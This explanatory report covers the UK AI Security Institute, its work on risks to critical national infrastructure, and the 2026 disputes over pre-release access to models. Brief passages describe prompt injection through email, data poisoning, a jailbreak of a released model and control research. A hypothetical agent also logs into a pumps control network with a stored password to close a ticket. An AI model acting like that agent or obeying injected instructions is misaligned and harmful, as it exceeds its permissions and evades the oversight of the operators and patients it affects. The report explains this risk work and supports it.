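# Government AI safety institutes and the study of weaknesses in critical national infrastructure

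## What a safety institute is and what counts as critical infrastructure

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without power to regulate the companies that build them. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025; both names are shortened to AISI. Other governments then set up their own institutes. These bodies concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Some concerns about these models involve services that a country cannot go long without, such as electricity, clean water, hospitals and payments. British officials call the vital parts of those services critical national infrastructure, or CNI.

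Protecting infrastructure is much older work than testing AI models, and different organisations do it. A water company, its regulator, a government department and a branch of the intelligence services may all help secure a single treatment works, but AISI has no direct role.

### What an institute does, and what it leaves to others

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before and after their release. *Our Research Agenda* describes its suite of more than 80 automated tests for cyber security, the field closest to infrastructure. The tasks rise in difficulty to roughly the level of a human expert. Automated tests are quick, but AISI's researchers found that they often miss the upper limit of what a model can do, so cyber and AI specialists also test models by hand. Some of this work involves agents, which are AI models that can use tools and carry out many steps without a person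 directing each one. The specialists look for the least human help an agent needs to finish a task.

Besides testing, AISI researches risks such as criminal misuse, the manipulation of people, and AI systems escaping human control. It shares its findings with British ministers and officials, and with the US government and other foreign partners. It also tells developers about dangerous abilities and weaknesses in safeguards that it finds in their models.

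A regulator can give orders. Ofcom, the communications regulator, is due to take charge of data centre security under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Data centres*, a UK government policy paper of March 2026, it could then demand information, enter premises, interview staff, direct interim security measures and impose daily fines. AISI has none of these powers over AI companies. If its staff conclude that a model is dangerous, they can tell the developer and ministers, but somebody else has to act.

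AISI covers a different subject from a cyber security agency such as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps to defend networks against any attacker with any tool. AISI studies AI systems, including the dangers they pose that have nothing to do with networks.

AISI is harder to distinguish from a standards body. Bodies such as the British Standards Institution publish technical specifications that industry committees have agreed, and contracts or laws can then require firms to follow them. AISI also turns research into "best practices, standards, and protocols" and tries to persuade developers to adopt them. But it mainly produces evidence about particular models, and a developer that ignores its advice breaks no rule.

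### What counts as critical

The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises on guarding sites and vetting staff, publishes the government's official definition. As NPSA's *Contact Us* page gives it, CNI consists of those assets, facilities, systems, networks and processes, together with the essential workers who run them, whose loss or compromise could have either of two results:

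- "major detrimental impact on the availability, integrity or delivery of essential services", counting services whose failure could kill or injure many people, and taking economic and social effects into account;
- "significant impact on national security, national defence, or the functioning of the state".

Whether infrastructure counts as critical depends on what would happen if it were lost, not on its size, owner or industry. NPSA's *Critical National Infrastructure* notes that only some of what lies within a sector is critical. A treatment works that supplies a city might well qualify, while a village pumping station would not. As an exception, some civil nuclear and chemical sites count as critical because of the harm they could do to people nearby, even where no essential service depends on them.

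The fourteen sectors are chemicals, civil nuclear, communications, data centres, defence, emergency services, energy, finance, food, government, health, space, transport and water. Many documents still list the total as thirteen, including the introduction to the list on NPSA's own page. That figure predates the government's addition of data centres. The law firm Pinsent Masons counts them as the fourteenth sector in Out-Law's *Value of data centres to UK economy highlighted by government action*.

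The UK added data centres to its critical national infrastructure (CNI) on 12 September 2024. According to the government's *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*, this was the first new designation since space and defence in 2015, and it covered the cloud operators that use the buildings, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The Record, a cyber security news site, reported that some individual sites, such as those holding government or defence data, already had CNI status. For the rest, the change brought a team of officials to watch for threats, priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre and other security agencies, and help coordinating the emergency services during an incident.

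It brought no security rules. Eighteen months later the UK government acknowledged that data centres still faced no minimum requirements for cyber security or for keeping their services running. The Bill would close this gap by bringing data centres under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which already place security duties on operators in energy, transport, water and health. It would cover sites whose computing equipment draws at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts where a company runs the site solely for its own needs. The Bill was not yet law at the end of November 2026. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) said the House of Lords was due to consider the latest Commons amendments on 7 December.

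### Who owns the assets and who protects them

Critical infrastructure has both public and private owners. Private companies run the water supply in England, while Scotland's main supplier is publicly owned. NHS trusts are public bodies. Data centres are mostly commercial, and ten operators take 80% of the data centre industry's revenue. Whoever runs a service is its operator. Government can advise the operator and a regulator can compel it to act, but the operator's own engineers have to replace a faulty controller or change a password.

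Each sector has at least one lead government department, such as the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs for water and the Department for Transport for transport. In some sectors the lead may come from a devolved administration. The department decides which assets in its sector count as CNI and must make sure they are protected. According to the Cabinet Office's *Public Summary of Sector Security and Resilience Plans 2018* (2019), it must also produce an annual plan for the sector, which the Cabinet Office commissions. To make the departments' information comparable, government devised a common method, which NCSC's *Criticalities and CNI Knowledge Base Industry Flyer* outlines. Officials start from an essential function, such as supplying drinking water, identify the systems that provide it and the organisations that operate those systems, and record what would happen if a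 system failed.

The NCSC gives technical advice, analyses threats and helps to manage major incidents. It is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. According to the ICO, the data protection regulator, the government formed it from GCHQ's information security arm and its cyber assessment centre, a national incident response team, and the cyber staff of the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, NPSA's predecessor. In its *Incident brochure*, the NCSC tells victims of attacks "We are not a regulator" and offers them free and confidential advice. That probably makes it easier for a company to admit to a breach. The Bill would add a formal channel through which the NCSC receives incident notifications alongside the regulators.

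NPSA, whose staff work within the security service MI5, covers fences, locks, guards, and the risk of an attack by an employee, none of which the NCSC covers. A smaller body, the UK National Authority for Counter Eavesdropping, deals with bugging and similar technical threats.

The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* (July 2026) announced the break-up of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the transfer of AISI to the Cabinet Office. Judging by the title of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026), cyber security policy seems to have moved to DCMS, the culture and media department, which now also covers digital matters.

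### Two kinds of computer in a water treatment works

A water company uses information technology (IT) to send bills, store customer records, plan shifts and answer email. It also uses operational technology (OT) in its treatment works. OT refers to computers that monitor or control physical equipment. Sensors measure the water's flow, cloudiness and chlorine level, and small industrial computers use the readings to adjust pumps, valves and chemical dosing minute by minute. Staff watch the values on a screen and step in when one drifts.

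If the billing system fails, the company loses money and perhaps its customers' data but can still supply water, whereas a failure in the dosing system may make the water unsafe to drink. OT is also harder to keep secure. Controllers stay in service for decades, many were built before anyone expected to connect them to a network, and installing a software fix can mean stopping a process that has to run day and night.

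The office network and the controllers are rarely fully separate. Managers want production figures on their office computers, and suppliers want to maintain the controllers remotely, so there are links between the two, and an intruder in the office network may find one. An attack can also stop operations without reaching the controllers. The Cabinet Office, in written evidence to Parliament on ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), pointed to the attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel carrier. The ransomware hit business computers, and the company shut the pipeline as a precaution.

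A vulnerability is any weakness that an attacker, an accident or a malfunction can turn into harm. A default password on a pump controller is one example, but vulnerabilities can also cause harm without an attacker. In July 2022, two data centres serving an NHS trust failed during a heatwave, taking down most clinical IT at three hospitals. The trust had £1.4 million in unplanned technology costs as a result.

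### How AI can endanger a service

People can use AI to attack infrastructure. For example, a criminal with modest skills might ask a model to find a flaw in a water company's remote-access software and write code to exploit it. AISI treats attacks on CNI as one of the main harms its cyber research should address, and it plans to study how much a model helps unskilled people do what they could not do with an internet search alone.

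AI that the operator has chosen to install can also cause harm. The treatment works might use an AI system to set the chlorine dose. If a storm made the river muddier than anything in the system's training data, the system could set the wrong dose even though nobody had attacked it. Somebody could also tamper with the sensor readings, and the system might then set a harmful dose while working exactly as designed.

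An AI agent can also reach a system without authorisation. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to clear a backlog of maintenance tickets, and it finds a stored password for the control network, logs in and changes a setting because that closes the ticket. Nobody intended an intrusion, but this is a small case of what officials call loss of control, where autonomous systems evade human oversight. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, a legal briefing for data centre operators, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed incidents in which their models proved able to conduct attacks without human instruction. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, published on 12 October 2026, ministers promised to explore changes to the Bill and the wider rules to better protect hospitals and utilities against loss of control.

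Finally, many services may come to depend on the same AI supplier. If a dozen water companies and hospital trusts all run on one firm's model, a bad update could disable them all at once, which is known as a common-cause failure. The nearest precedent, which did not involve AI, was a fault at the security software firm CrowdStrike in the summer of 2024. According to the UK government, it disrupted the systems that hold appointments, prescriptions and health records at 60% of GP practices. Each practice could have followed all the security advice and still lost access to its records for the day.

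### Why the work is split

AISI's testing is most relevant to deliberate attacks and runaway agents, because both depend heavily on what a model can do. Even for these threats, it measures only part of the risk. If AISI finds that a new model can complete a long attack on a cyber range (a simulated network built for practice), the danger to a particular water company still depends on whether its control network can be reached from outside, which fixes its engineers have installed, and whether staff can dose the water by hand for a week. The company knows these things, and the NCSC knows which attackers are active and what they are after, but neither is in a position to spend weeks testing an unreleased model.

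The AI Security Institute works with the NCSC and the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a government partnership, to try to identify attacks that would do serious harm. It then works out which capabilities a model would need to assist those attacks and builds tests for them. It also plans cyber ranges that imitate operational technology as well as office networks. The weak point is the choice of scenario, because a rigorous test can still measure a skill that no attacker would need at a real industrial site.

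Merging AISI and the NCSC might speed things up, but the operators, who have the most detailed knowledge, would remain outside. So far the government has chosen joint work instead. AISI and the NCSC are examining how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The Cabinet Office has promised to settle the details of any new measures with the operators who would have to carry them out. Two pilots have used frontier AI to help find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems, but their results may not apply to privately run infrastructure such as a water company's pumps.

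This division of labour works worst for dependence on a shared supplier. AISI can examine the supplier's model, and each operator can read its own contract. But those contracts may each be sensible, so only somebody who sees all of them can spot the risk of many operators relying on one firm. The lead department is most likely to be able to do this, if it asks operators which AI they use.

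## How the UK built its institute

AISI grew out of a taskforce that the British government set up in April 2023, seven months before the institute launched. Ministers first called the taskforce the Foundation Model Taskforce and later the Frontier AI Taskforce. According to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), the institute built directly on the taskforce's work. A New York Times report of May 2026, carried by the Indian Express, traced the idea to a Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of progress had surprised even them.

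The taskforce hired quickly. Its first progress report, dated 7 September 2023, covers eleven weeks of work. By then the team had an advisory board of national security and machine-learning specialists, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and had recruited professors from Oxford and Cambridge. By 30 October it had tripled its research capacity, hired from OpenAI and helped to establish the UK's fastest supercomputer.

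Sunak announced the institute in November 2023 at the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. By February 2024 its staff had begun testing models before release. In April 2024 they published Inspect, their software for running such tests, and in May they announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit people there.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change from "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in Munich on 14 February 2025. (The OECD's entry dates it to January, apparently by mistake.) UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reported the government's explanation that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI also gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office.

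AISI's latest large sum, an additional £120 million, came in the Budget of 28 October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) had promised the money four days earlier for testing new systems, research and developing technical standards. Professional Security, a trade magazine, confirmed that the Chancellor, John Healey, included it in the Budget.

### Which department it belongs to

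AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office. On 30 November 2026, however, the page on its website for the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) by de Zoete and Burnikell, AISI's two directors, still placed the institute in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Burnham had announced DSIT's abolition in July.

Under the July changes, the UK government also made the Cabinet Office responsible for AI strategy and the public sector's use of AI. It created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, with a new AI Taskforce that shares only its name with the 2023 one. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attends cabinet and splits his job between the Cabinet Office and the new business and science department.

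The reorganisation had many critics. The Institute for Government, a think tank, argued that DSIT had been a rare example of a well-planned department because it brought related policies together. According to Raconteur, the think tank also estimates that setting up a new department costs at least £15 million, and that the lost productivity costs much more. Ian Hogarth, AISI's own chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. This is a particular danger for AISI because its specialists could earn far more in industry.

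Grace Carter of the software company Elastic, quoted in the cyber security publication SC Media UK, raised a different worry. AI policy and cyber policy now sit in different parts of government, and she questioned what that would mean for bodies such as AISI and the NCSC that depend on working closely together. The split probably poses more risk to policy than to daily technical work. A dispute between the two policy teams now has to go to two sets of ministers, while the NCSC remains part of GCHQ and its experts can still call AISI's.

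In return, AISI is closer to the prime minister. Its directors told Burnham in their November letter that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them. Burnham read that conclusion to a parliamentary committee. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

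Some of this predates the move. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, was already the prime minister's adviser on AI while the institute belonged to DSIT. She was due to give up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026, but the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that she would stay on as AISI's vice-chair and as security adviser to the AI Taskforce. She therefore still links AISI to the prime minister's office, though no longer full-time. The government promised to appoint a new prime ministerial adviser in due course.

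### The parts of the design

The UK's approach combines six features: technical staff from AI companies and universities, public money and computing power, a place inside government, links to security agencies, published science, and no power to approve or ban an AI model. Other governments have copied only some of these features.

The staff matter most, because without people who can test a model, a government has to rely on the developer's account of what it can do. AISI hires from AI companies, universities and the intelligence agencies. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in May 2026, had been a senior AI officer at GCHQ. Apart from senior leaders, staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service, but many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join. Some described the job as a government "tour of duty", which implies that they expect to leave,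 so AISI has to keep recruiting to replace them.

Hiring from the industry also creates conflicts of interest. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, and he sold his stake after joining. A researcher who hopes to return to the industry has a less visible conflict that selling shares does not remove.

Published staff numbers differ because they count different people at different times. AISI's website still mentions "over 30 technical staff", which matches its progress report of May 2024. Two years later, the New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in total. In October 2026, the minister referred to "over a hundred exceptional technical experts", a narrower group, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Either AISI grew over the summer or the newspaper counted only technical staff. A figure of about 250 also circulates,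 but neither the newspaper nor the minister supports it. If it is accurate, it probably includes policy, operations and support staff. The safest estimate is somewhat more than 100 technical specialists.

The New York Times put the government's backing for AISI at £360 million. According to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV, the equivalent US body receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's annual budget. That implies AISI gets about $80 million (£60 million) a year, so the £360 million is presumably a total over several years. At that rate, the new £120 million would cover about two years' spending, but its effect on any one year depends on how the government spreads it.

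Some of the money pays for computing power. AISI's testers may send thousands of automated prompts to one model to look for a way past its safeguards, and an agent can use a lot of computing power on a single attempt at a long task. Without its own computing power, AISI would have to rely on the companies whose models it tests to provide it.

Because AISI is part of government, it has regular contact with people who handle secret intelligence, which a university laboratory would struggle to get. It works with the NCSC, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which does research for the armed forces, and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. AISI says these partners give it insight into existing threats. The NCSC also works with the AISI team that tries to break the safeguards on AI models, and Dstl helps to assess the risks of frontier models. These links also tie the institute's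 priorities to those of the security agencies, which may be less interested in harms that no hostile state or criminal intends.

AISI publishes much of its science. Anyone can download Inspect and run the same kinds of test. AISI has also released AgentHarm, a set of tasks for checking whether agents refuse harmful requests, and ControlArena, a collection of simulated company systems in which researchers can try out ways of restraining an untrustworthy AI. In December 2025 it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing. It also supports outside research. By February 2026 its Alignment Project, which has several funders, had raised £27 million and chosen 60 projects.

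AISI shares much of its research only with selected government agencies and companies, and its public agenda leaves out the details of its work on dual-use science, meaning research that could help produce either medicines or weapons. The obvious reason is that a reliable method of extracting weapons instructions would help people who want to cause harm. As a result, outsiders have to trust AISI on some of the most serious risks it studies.

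Finally, AISI has no regulatory power. Companies may be more willing to show an unreleased model to researchers who cannot ban it. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks safeguards, said companies try to fix the problems he reports and then tell AISI what they have done. But AISI's researchers do not learn how companies train their leading models, and companies can refuse access to the models themselves.

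In his October speech, Narayan recalled the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors after earlier child labour laws failed for lack of enforcement. He argued that laws need expert institutions behind them. AISI, by contrast, has the experts but no law to enforce. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026), an article for the parliamentary magazine The House, described it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder.

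So far the government has given AISI more influence over standards instead. Burnham has asked AI companies to work with AISI on new standards, and it is due to publish proposals for international ones before the next G20 meeting in Miami. He has also offered its expertise to other countries. The standards will be advisory unless Parliament or other governments write them into law, in which case AISI will have shaped binding rules without becoming a regulator.

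### What it studies, and where infrastructure appears

AISI published its research agenda in May 2025 and called it a snapshot. The agenda covers eleven areas. Six concern particular risks, two concern methods of measurement, and the last three in the table below concern solutions.

| Research area | Subject | Connection to infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | People using AI to attack computer systems | Attacks on CNI are a named example |
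| Dual-use science | AI help with science that has dangerous uses | AISI withholds the details |
| Criminal misuse | AI help with other crimes | None stated |
| Autonomous systems | AI acting harmfully without human oversight | None stated, but the team borrows methods from nuclear and aviation safety |
| Societal resilience | The effects of AI as its use spreads | Risks to CNI from AI inside core systems are a named example |
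| Human influence | AI that persuades, deceives or manipulates people | Indirect: tricking people can be part of a cyber attack |
| Science of evaluations | Whether tests are accurate and support their conclusions | Indirect |
| Capabilities post-training | How to draw out the best performance a model can give | Indirect: includes building agents for cyber tests |
| Safeguard analysis | Whether people can defeat the protections on AI systems | Includes attacks on working AI that damage critical systems |
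| Control | Monitoring and restricting AI that may work against its users | Mainly concerns AI inside AI companies |
| Alignment | How to make AI systems honest and prevent them from attempting harm | None stated |

Besides measuring the danger, the cyber misuse team builds collections of harmful and harmless requests to help developers decide what a model should refuse. It also studies ways to give defenders better access to powerful models than attackers get. It plans to ask cyber experts which kinds of organisation AI-assisted attacks threaten most, which could show whether, say, a small water company needs help sooner than a large bank.

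AISI's work on societal resilience is the most relevant to a treatment works that installs AI to set its chlorine dose. AISI started this work in 2025 because nobody had a clear picture of how critical sectors were using AI. Its researchers planned to combine usage data with interviews, case studies and visits. Their concerns include overreliance on AI, unreliable outputs that endanger health, and instability when many agents interact. AISI intended to gather evidence first and then develop remedies with outside experts.

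Safeguard analysis deals with attackers who turn an organisation's own AI against it. They might corrupt the data a model learns from (data poisoning) or hide instructions in a document that an agent will later read (prompt injection). For example, if a hospital trust lets an agent read incoming email, an attacker could use a single message to instruct it to send out patient records. AISI has offered the public rewards for finding attacks of this kind.

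The control team is mainly concerned with AI that developers use inside their own companies, where an agent may have access to sensitive code and to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. This is a sensible place to start, since a failure there could affect every customer. However, lessons from the team's simulated software companies may not carry over to cases like the stray maintenance agent that logs into a control network for pumps and valves. The October Budget put £40 million into a separate National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents.

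### Whether the new name narrowed the remit

When ministers launched the institute, they said it would "explore all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the loss of human control. The 2025 announcement said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". eWeek, a technology news site, compared the two statements and called the change a significant departure. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* collected similar complaints, including comments on AISI's LinkedIn page that safety covers far more than security.

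When Kyle announced the new name, he said the institute's work "won't change". SecurityInformed (2025) also quoted him calling the new arrangements "the logical next step" and saying a government's main job is to keep its citizens safe.

AISI's record before the name change partly supports Kyle. Its first technical report on leading models, in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, agents, and the strength of safeguards. It did not cover bias, even though the institute's founding aims mentioned it. The new name therefore largely described what staff on the main testing programme were already doing.

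Three months after the renaming, AISI's agenda still included some social harms, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, political and commercial manipulation, job losses, and the mass spread of AI-generated content, which overlaps heavily with misinformation. AISI later published a large study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science*.

The critics are right about bias, however. None of the eleven research areas covers it, and the government had explicitly ruled it out as a focus. This makes the gap harder to close than if AISI had merely neglected the subject, because staff would now have to explain why they were departing from a public statement by ministers. The exclusion also affects essential services. If a hospital trust used an AI system that wrongly gave some ethnic groups lower priority for treatment, patients would be harmed without any attacker, and AISI would have a clear reason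 to investigate only if the societal resilience team treated the error as an unreliable output that endangers health.

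## How the institute gets access to models

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the company that built it grants permission, called pre-deployment access. This lets AISI examine a model while the developer can still change it, and gives ministers some warning of what is coming. No British law requires a company to grant this access, and in September 2026 Anthropic released a model that AISI had not seen.

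### One test from start to finish

A test begins with a voluntary agreement between AISI and the developer. The Indian Express reported that AISI has such agreements with the major AI companies. Companies had agreed at the Bletchley summit to early testing, but in 2024 a committee of MPs found that AISI could not get some developers' models before release. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to name any company that had refused. Access seems to have improved since then. Narayan (2025) said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that AISI had tested more than 30 models, some before release and some after.

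The developer next supplies a version of the model, and that choice limits what AISI can learn. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both released in June 2026, share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and goes only to vetted organisations that use it to defend networks. Testers can use Fable 5 to see how well the safeguards hold, but they need something like Mythos 5 to learn what the model could do if the safeguards failed. AISI had both before release, as a minister told the House of Lords in an exchange transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

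Some developers have given the institute more than a finished model. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information. They also had data on its classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. A tester who knows how a classifier behaves can look for gaps in it directly.

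How much access an institute needs depends on what it is studying. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on communications policy, noted that a researcher checking for unlawful discrimination may need only a system's inputs and outputs, whereas studying the damage from misuse may require far more access. One respondent to its consultation suggested copying the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which keeps a team inside each of the city's major banks. RUSI, a British defence think tank, argued in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that testers will need more access as models become more sophisticated.

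Testers have little time with a model before it launches. In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, AISI, the US government, private testers and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the US government up to 30 days of access. The developer sets the launch date, so if it delivers a model late, testers usually have less time to test it.

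AISI then tells the developer what it found. The developer may fix the weakness, dispute the finding or release the model anyway. eWeek reported that the government researchers' findings had informed changes Anthropic made to its defences in 2025. But in the Lords exchange, a peer claimed that AISI had found ways around the safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including one that might yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister confirmed the testing but did not address the claim.

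A developer can also cite the testing in its own defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists AISI among the testers and says that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of dangerous requests.

The public sees only part of the results. AISI publishes research, but techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) described that report's figures as aggregated, which makes them more useful for following the field than for judging one product. The government is also reluctant to say which models AISI can access. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access that Google DeepMind gave it to Gemini 3. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that ministers do not give "a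 running commentary on models being tested". The public therefore often depends on the developer to disclose a test.

Government receives more of AISI's findings, and some of them reach operators as advice. After testing Mythos 5, AISI worked with the NCSC to advise companies and regulators, and the minister said many basic precautions would blunt the new capabilities. A water company would receive that advice but might not see the test results behind it.

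### The American restrictions of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it suspended both models for everyone. Even the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, was affected, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

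Researchers at Amazon had prompted the trouble by getting past Fable 5's safeguards and having the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this was routine defensive work. It said that several weaker models had found the same flaws and that every model it tried could write the same code. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* that Anthropic had prioritized keeping its consumer model on sale over safety, and that the administration had acted reluctantly.

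Anthropic then trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, tested the safeguards before and after the change. This case of a developer changing its product in response to an outside finding is much better documented than the changes of 2025, but the finding came from Amazon, and Anthropic was under a government order when it acted.

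On 26 June the US government restored access to Mythos 5 for around 100 organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed this publicly (Fortune, 2026).

AISI had finished its pre-release tests before the order, but the order exposed a weakness in its position. The order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, so its terms would have covered British staff in AISI's San Francisco office as well as those in London.

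The administration was also taking more control over OpenAI's releases. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, citing one unnamed source, that the White House had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. OpenAI confirmed the next day that it would limit the release after talks with officials, but said it did not want such reviews to become the norm. In July, two unnamed people told CNBC that the companies' partner lists would now need government approval. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported both this claim and a White House official's denial that the government approves releases at all.

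### A withheld model and a reported request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged this that month in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quoted him as saying Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing.

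De Zoete also offered some reassurance, saying that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and was still in daily contact with the industry, including Anthropic. Mint quoted him as saying that AISI could test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", which is a narrower promise than testing every important model.

In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete dated 7 September, Byrne (2026) had already objected that his committee first asked to meet AISI in July and was eventually given a date when its members would be away. A committee's difficulty in questioning AISI staff matters because ministers point to AISI when Parliament asks how they are handling the risks of AI.

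Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5.1 went on general release, so AISI could presumably still test it as a customer. AISI could not examine Mythos 5.1, the less restricted configuration, which is more useful for measuring what a capable attacker might do.

Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cyber policy. An unnamed senior US official defended it by saying "they're American companies". According to Business Standard, an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond. The British government said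 only that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and the companies.

An official on each side therefore supported the story, so the White House probably did make the request. The scope of the request is much less certain. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) described an American review that would come before AISI's. This could delay AISI's tests by days, or it could mean that AISI received models too late to influence their release. The US official also said that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". Yet AISI had tested both Mythos 5 and Astra before their release, so either American testers had already finished with those models or the policy was newer than he suggested.

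It is also unclear whether the request explains why Mythos 5.1 was missing. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* said it did, but the passages journalists quoted from de Zoete's letter don't include that reason. Anthropic may have acted at the White House's request, or it may have restricted a powerful model to American partners out of caution after the June order.

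### The restoration in October

On 11 October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the White House had reversed its ban. LBC's account of the same report attributed the reversal to lobbying by Narayan, the AI minister.

Narayan publicly confirmed the next day that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", but he did not name the others. Argon is a Google model, and the reported White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. His statement shows that AISI had at least one leading American model in October, but not that Anthropic had handed over Mythos 5.1.

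Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, but Narayan said he was very confident that it would be able to test the latest models because of the government's conversations with the Americans. He was more guarded about how long this would last, saying that a country reliant on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Whether access should be compulsory

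Critics of the voluntary system argue that AISI has no power to stop a launch. If its staff find a serious danger a week beforehand, the decision to release is left to a company that has already promised the product to customers. In the Lords exchange of June 2026, the peer who raised the Fable 5 findings called voluntary cooperation "wholly insufficient" and asked ministers to let AISI delay or prevent a launch. Anthropic objected to the June order, but it also said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

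The British government has moved away from such a law, at least for now. In June 2025 an MP asked about compulsory testing, and Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered in July that the government would bring forward AI legislation. By June 2026 the minister in the Lords was instead pointing to existing regulators, which she said best understood the risks in their own sectors. In his October speech Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but did not commit to compulsory testing.

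The minister defended the voluntary system by saying that developers give AISI early access because they respect it. This argument has some merit. A law can require a company to hand over a finished model, but useful conversations with the engineers and a candid account of where the safeguards are weak are much harder to require. A company that expects its tester to block a launch has a reason to volunteer less. Informal arrangements can also change as quickly as the technology, while an Act of Parliament may take years to amend.

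The events of 2026 do not clearly settle the argument. Critics can point out that AISI never received a model and had no legal remedy. But the failure they usually describe is a company ignoring a warning, which did not happen here. Nobody else outside the United States received the model either, so power over launches in Britain would not have helped much.

The defenders can say that access returned without a court case, but it took up to six weeks, measured from the launch of Mythos 5.1 to Narayan's announcement. In that time, Anthropic and OpenAI launched three more models on a single day. AISI's good relations with the companies gave it little protection once the White House wanted something different.

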